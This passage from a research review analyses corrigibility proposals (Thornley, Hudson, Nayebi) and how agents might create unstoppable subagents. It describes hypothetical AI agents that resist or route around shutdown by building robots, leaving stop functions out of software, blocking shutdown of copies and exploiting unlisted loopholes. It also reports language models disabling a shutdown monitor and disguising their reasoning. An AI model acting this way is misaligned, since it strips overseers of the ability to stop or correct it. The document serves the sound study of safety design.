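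By the same reasoning, if the signal goes only to a copy, the original runs for just as long but loses a useful worker. Suppose the copy would make 10 more paperclips before the original's earliest possible shutdown, and blocking the copy's button would mean making 1 fewer. The original then gains 9 by blocking it, whenever its own shutdown comes, so Neutrality favours blocking unless the agent has some other goal that forbids it. Threatening to shut the original down in response won't deter it either. In another of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent steals $2 rather than earning $1, although stealing makes early shutdown very likely. A single signal that stopped the original and all its copies together would remove this reason to protect them, but someone would have to make sure it reached every copy.

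The argument about altered copies depends on how much the parent needs from the new agent. If the parent wants an equal it can trust with its whole goal, a failed training run could be a disaster, and Salib's point gives it a reason for caution. The parent needs much less from a subagent with a narrow job. It could train a copy to schedule deliveries and check the copy's work, without caring what the copy would do in other circumstances. The parent might also remove the copy's neutrality by accident. POST comes from a special reward for varying the trajectory length, and further training without that reward might gradually remove it.

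Many subagents aren't copies of the parent. The crane software is an ordinary program with no neutrality to inherit, and the parent can write it without a stop function and without solving an alignment problem. The parent might also hire another developer's model, which is already capable and follows instructions. Whether that model stops on command depends on how its developer trained it and who can reach its controls. A neutral parent will pay extra for a stoppable model only if it has a separate reason to want one.

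A critic of the 2024 proposal similarly objected that an ordinary goal-maximiser might be simpler to build than a neutral agent, so a neutral agent would build the maximiser unless instructed otherwise. Thornley agreed that agents with the full range of corrigible behaviour have an advantage here. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, Thornley also accepted that it is hard to ensure an agent always prefers to create shutdownable subagents.

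People may still notice when a neutral agent builds other agents. It won't give anything up for secrecy that only delays its own shutdown, so it will often build in plain view. Thornley adds that developers would find it easier to watch for the creation of non-neutral agents than for every possible way of resisting shutdown. This is probably right for a large training run, which is hard to miss. It is less reassuring for a background script among thousands, which the agent can leave unreported without sacrificing anything. Monitors would also need to decide which programs count as agents, the same question that made simple penalties easy to get around.

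### A robot built in advance

In the cases so far, the agent builds something unstoppable because it is cheaper or more productive. In another example from the 2025 paper, a neutral agent has a reason to build a robot to resist the agent's shutdown. The agent makes $2 over its first two steps and is waiting for news. If the news is bad, it will make nothing at the third step and shut down after that. If the news is good, it could make another $3 at the third step, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist this early shutdown if the news is good.

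| | Bad news, late shutdown: $2 | Good news, early shutdown: $2 | Good news, late shutdown: $5 | Expected total given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 50% | 40% | 10% | $2.50 |
| Robot | 50% | 10% | 40% | $3.33 |

Given early shutdown, the agent has $2 either way. Given late shutdown, the robot raises the expected total from $2.50 to $3.33, so if the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The robot moves good-news cases from early shutdown to late shutdown without making the news any better, which raises the average for late shutdown and leaves the average for early shutdown unchanged. Soares and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "managing the news", the same fault that led their own agent to build an arm that pressed the button on tails.

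The agent needs the robot because the agent wouldn't resist shutdown itself. Once the good news has arrived, resisting, like the original Resist option, would mean giving something up just to change when shutdown comes, which a neutral agent won't do. To get the benefit, it has to commit itself beforehand or build something else that will resist.

Thornley's main reply is that such commitments cost something. If the robot costs $1, building it lowers the agent's expected total from $2 to $1 given early shutdown, and from $2.50 to $2.33 given late shutdown, so not building is better in both cases. But an agent that gives the two shutdown times equal weight will still build any robot that costs less than about 42 cents. If the good news were worth $300 instead of $3, it would pay up to about $42. Making robots expensive therefore prevents building only if the price rises with what the agent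 stands to gain.

Thornley also expects the cheapest robot to be one that people would notice, so they could step in. If a neutral agent can build a secret robot for $1 or an open one for 50 cents, it prefers the open one, even if that makes its own immediate shutdown 99% likely. The agent has this preference when secrecy would only help keep it running. If people who knew about the robot might disable it and leave the agent alone, secrecy could be worth paying for, as it was with the successor.

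If the easiest commitment to make is secret, Thornley thinks it will probably be fairly harmless. The agent could get most of the benefit by arranging to shut itself down immediately after all but the very best news. It would then have little to gain from a robot that resists shutdown. This would be safer than having a robot guard the button, but the agent would not get much work done if it shut itself down after most news.

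## A separate problem, or a goal that new agents inherit? 2024 to 2026

Rubi Hudson, the University of Toronto researcher whom Thornley cites on subagents, had already argued that they were a separate problem. *Simplifying Corrigibility* (Hudson, 2024) reduces the five desiderata to one, that the agent does not try to prevent its own shutdown. Obeying the shutdown command follows from that once people have set up a channel for sending it. Desiderata 3 and 5 are meant to keep the agent useful.

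Hudson treats Desideratum 4 as part of safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent away from drastic actions that nobody can undo. Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to build an incorrigible one. But it would be comparably disastrous for the AI to steer an asteroid into the Earth or start a nuclear war, and preventing those is not usually considered part of corrigibility. Hudson groups all three under safe exploration because they would kill everyone or do irreversible damage.

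The split exists because only resistance to shutdown is "anti-natural", Hudson's word for a property that designers can't straightforwardly capture by ranking end states (the states of the world that the agent might bring about). The 2015 paper found that ranking shutdown below or above carrying on gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause the button press. Caution is easier to express, because designers can rank an end state higher the more it resembles the starting state and the easier it is to return to the starting state. They can write that ranking into the agent's ordinary goal.

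Moving caution into the ordinary goal would help utility indifference in the same way as Holtman's penalty g_c. If U_N rated unstoppable cranes badly, that rating would still affect the agent's early choices. Hudson still has doubts about utility indifference, partly because it gives the agent an incentive to manipulate information and partly because such an exact balance is fragile.

This approach depends on a solution to the low-impact problem, which Hudson says does not yet exist. The construction project shows why one might be hard to find. A tower block changes the site far more than a few missing lines of code do, so a preference for the starting state penalizes the building but hardly penalizes the missing stop function. Reversibility is a better guide, since people can't easily restore the site while the cranes keep running. But someone still has to devise a measure that penalizes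 leaving the cranes running and allows the tower to be built.

### Harms's objections

In the comments, Max Harms, who had argued in a series of posts that corrigibility should be the only goal of a potentially superintelligent AI, questioned Hudson's use of "anti-natural". He gave the example of an AI in a simple grid that has to eat apples without ever walking within five squares of a flag. No ranking of end states can express this goal, because the final layout doesn't show where the AI walked, yet the goal is easy to train. Hudson replied that a grid is simple enough for designers to specify every forbidden path, but that they can't specify every way of manipulating people.

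Harms then gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for each backflip. The number of backflips doesn't show in any snapshot of the world either, and the task is too complex for anyone to list the paths. Harms asked why such goals should be treated as special if machines can easily learn to care about the past. Hudson answered that the robot has to learn only some kinds of backflip, whereas an AI has to avoid every kind of manipulation.

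This answer works against Hudson's own treatment of Desideratum 4. An agent also has to avoid creating every kind of unstoppable machine, so the requirement is hard in the way that matters here, whether or not it is anti-natural. It has one advantage over avoiding manipulation, because a machine still running at the end is part of the end state. On manipulation, another commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Hudson conceded that the tools for low-impact, reversible action did not yet exist, and hoped to use them, once they did, to buy time to fully align the AI.

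Harms prefers a different meaning of "anti-natural", which he attributes to Nate Soares, first author on the 2015 paper. In this sense, a goal is anti-natural if pursuing it requires ways of thinking that selection for intelligence works against. For example, intelligent agents tend to keep track of scarce resources and bottlenecks. Desideratum 4 looks more anti-natural by this test, since an agent with that habit will notice that a stop function takes time to write and that somebody might use it.

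### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's later paper *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, does address Desideratum 4. Hudson says that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable, incorrigible one. The paper's main result is a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one, which it defines as a goal that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels. It treats shutdown as one kind of goal update.

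The recipe has four parts:

1. The agent gets a way to reject updates at no cost. Every action *a* then comes in two versions: a₀ rejects any update that arrives during the action, and a₁ accepts it.
2. Both versions receive the same basic score, which is the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes a₀.
3. The accepting version, a₁, earns a small bonus, δ.
4. The agent maximises the score of its current action only. The score already includes a prediction about the future, so the agent can still plan.

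In symbols, the score for taking version i of an action in state s is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0,

where Q_G is the predicted total reward under the original goal G.

Hudson's example is an agent that must reach a target tile by crossing another tile that may send a shutdown request. A button off the direct route disables these requests. Without added penalties or rewards, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If developers penalise refusal, it detours to push the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests. The numbers in the table are illustrative: reaching the target earns the agent 10 points, the detour loses it 1 point, a request arrives half the time, and δ is 0.5.

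| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Push the button first, reject requests | 9 | 9 |
| Push the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts requests, which is what its developers want. They don't have to list the ways of blocking a request, because any way that loses the agent utility scores worse than rejecting the request directly, which loses none, and the bonus makes accepting better still. If blocking lost no utility, the result would be a tie, so Hudson advises making sure that disrupting the update channel loses the agent at least a little.

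Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until an update request arrives, the agent performs as well on its original goal as it did before the transformation. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. Both results apply to goals that assign no value to the agent having a particular goal.

### Passing the goal on

The basic recipe doesn't satisfy Desideratum 4. Like utility indifference, it scores early choices as though the agent will never be shut down. So if leaving out the crane's stop function is worth 100 points and writing it is worth 99, the transformed agent leaves it out.

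Another problem is that the agent's free rejection applies only to updates to itself, so the predictions still include the possibility that people stop the cranes. That might lower the value of stoppable cranes from, say, 99 to 60, and give the agent a much stronger reason to build cranes that people can't stop.

Hudson's extension is meant to achieve recursive corrigibility. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives its holder reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. This definition includes the later generations of agents that a literal reading of Desideratum 4 leaves out.

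First, the extension lets the agent also reject updates to all the agents descended from it, without losing points. Its predictions now assume that nobody stops the cranes, which brings the stoppable ones back up to 99. Second, the agent loses points for any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst values any action could have. If those values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 brings the unstoppable cranes down to −1, so the agent writes the stop function.

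Hudson states that this does not reduce performance when nobody requests an update, but the theorem measures performance by the goal that already includes the penalty. The agent still loses a point under the original goal. Desiderata 4 and 5 still conflict, and the extension puts Desideratum 4 first however much the stop function lowers performance.

The penalty applies to a set of actions, A_NRC, that the paper assumes is known. The designers have to supply this set, because neither the agent nor the theorem determines what belongs in it. Hudson says a full definition of which actions create new agents is beyond the paper's scope. For the short term, the paper suggests approximating the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss the crane software, which is an ordinary program. It would also miss an agent that hires another developer's finished model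 or starts one from a saved file.

This escapes the 2015 objection to penalties only within the model, where the set is assumed to be complete and so leaves no loophole. Outside the model, the agent can still look for an unstoppable machine that its designers failed to list. Hudson makes much the same objection to penalties for blocking shutdown, arguing that designers should discourage all such actions through their shared properties instead of one at a time. The basic recipe does that for the agent's own shutdown, but the extension goes back to using a list for new agents.

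The extension does shrink the reward for finding a loophole. With the free rejection in place, an unlisted unstoppable crane gains the agent only 1 point, by avoiding the deduction for a stop function. Without the free rejection, the gain would be 40 points, because a stoppable crane might be stopped. An agent with less to gain has less reason to search for a loophole, though a maximiser will still take the 1 point if it finds one.

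Letting the agent reject updates without penalty also creates a risk. The agent predicts what would happen if it used this power, and the simplest way to make those predictions accurate is to give it a real veto over every agent descended from it. If training then failed to instil the preference for accepting updates, the agent could use that veto to keep all its descendants running.

### Hudson's experiments

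Hudson tested the basic recipe in two small grid environments. The agents were neural networks trained with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts reward.

In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target, each of which sent a shutdown signal with 90% probability. Only one tile was a designated channel, and each tile had its own button to disable it. The agent was meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other. Hudson compared the transformed agent with a standard agent, two agents that earned a small or large reward for shutting down, and one that could not refuse designated requests. Hudson trained each design 64 times.

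With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted designated shutdown in 89% of runs; a signal was due in 90%. The standard agent accepted in 6%, and the large reward raised this only to 9%. The agent that couldn't refuse never shut down through the designated channel, and in 62.5% of runs it pushed the button that disabled it. When neither tile was active, the transformed agent reached the target every time.

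The second environment tested goal changes. The agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but some of the unripe fruit was supervised. Picking a supervised fruit triggered an update 90% of the time. Accepting the update replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to ignore the supervision while picking and accept any update that followed.

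Across 32 training runs, the transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for the standard agent. An agent given a large reward for updating did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting in 96% of episodes, but accepted in only 74% when fruit was scarce. The agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked 0.33 supervised pieces per episode, while the standard agent picked 7.8.

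These are clear results for an agent's own shutdown, but neither environment lets an agent create another, so they don't test the recursive extension. A third experiment doesn't test it either. In that experiment, three language models wrote code under a monitor that would shut them down for cheating. When Hudson replaced their original goal with a description of the transformed one, the rate at which they disabled the monitor fell from 73% to 1%. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do it, so the drop may show only that they followed an instruction. Their attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to almost none, which is harder to attribute to instruction-following because the prompt did not forbid such attempts.

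### Nayebi's ranked components

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts caution into the agent's utility function directly, as Hudson had suggested in 2024, but ranks it above the task. The setting is a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its utility has five components, from the highest priority to the lowest:

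- **Deference:** the assistant gains by waiting for approval and loses by acting without it or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** it loses by changing the chance that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** it gains if everything it says is true and loses otherwise.
- **Caution:** it loses by changing how well a range of other objectives could be met. This adapts a 2020 method called attainable utility preservation.
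- **Task:** it gains by doing its job well.

The assistant multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that the lower components can't outweigh a violation of deference. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task scores run from −1 to 1. Acting without approval moves deference from +7 to −7, a loss of 14. The most the assistant could gain in return is 8 points from truthfulness, 3 from caution and 2 from the task, a total of 13, so it waits.

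For games with many rounds, Nayebi adds an action called *spawn*, which starts a new agent with its own code, model weights or prompt. The definition of corrigibility now requires every spawned agent to shut down on request, not tamper with the off switch, and spawn only agents that do the same. Like Hudson's definition, it applies to all later generations of agents.

Theorem 3 is the main result for this longer game and, according to the abstract, extends the guarantee to "self-spawning agents". It limits the probability that the assistant will ever act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step, even if the assistant has learned the five components imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Creating an unstoppable agent is not one of these failures, and the proof has no step about spawned agents. Nayebi defines *spawn* so that each new agent inherits the five components. The theorem therefore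 assumes that new agents have the right values, without showing that the assistant would choose to give them those values.

If new agents inherit the goal, one could apply the theorem to each of them separately, as long as each also deals with a person who can approve its actions. But the risks add up across agents, so if the theorem limits each agent's chance of failure to one in a thousand, it gives no useful limit on the chance that at least one of a thousand agents fails.

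The theorem also requires that the assistant place little value on later rounds, because otherwise a large enough gain later could outweigh a violation now. The discount factor is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point in this one, and Hudson's gridworld agents used 0.95. Nayebi claims in the proof that designers can meet the conditions by adjusting the weights if the factor is below a limit of at most one third. But all the conditions can hold together only if the factor is below one ninth, because the top three weights must each exceed the weight on caution, and raising them also raises what later rounds could be worth.

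At a factor of one tenth, the theorem's limit on failure over ten rounds multiplies the assistant's errors by about 1.1 billion, before allowing for the safety margins between the weights. For higher factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, but doesn't work out that case.

The inheritance rule covers only what the assistant creates with *spawn*. The assistant could instead write the crane software as an ordinary program, which wouldn't inherit the components. Deference still requires the assistant to ask first, so a person could notice that the stop function is missing. But the assistant doesn't have to mention this, because a truthful message can leave out crucial information, as Nayebi acknowledges. The caution component would discourage writing such a program only if one of its other objectives depended on people being able to stop the cranes.

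A version Nayebi published in February 2026 adds an objective that penalises the assistant for changing its own components or their weights, but it doesn't cover other programs the assistant writes. Nayebi also says in that version that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Checking what an agent has built

If inheritance can fail, for instance because an attacker overwrites a new agent's values, people might try to check each agent before letting it run. Nayebi's Proposition 4 shows that no program can do this for every possible agent. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does something forbidden if and only if P finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will ever misbehave could also tell whether P will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem,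 in general.

The result also affects Hudson's list of forbidden actions. If an agent can write any program, no procedure can determine for every such program whether it will ever resist shutdown. People can still check particular programs, and a simple crane controller with a stop function may be easy to verify.

Nayebi states in Proposition 5 that checking becomes feasible if people ask only whether an agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. They can then simulate the agent many times and estimate how often it misbehaves. An agent that waits until after the last simulated step to misbehave will pass. The test in the proof also accepts any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so an agent that ignored a shutdown command in one run out of a hundred would usually count as safe.

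Designers could do without a universal checker by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The agent could then create only approved kinds of agent, such as copies of a design that people have already verified. Nayebi's inheritance rule does something similar for spawned agents. A rule like this would block many harmless programs, and it would cover the crane software only if the designers had counted it as an agent.
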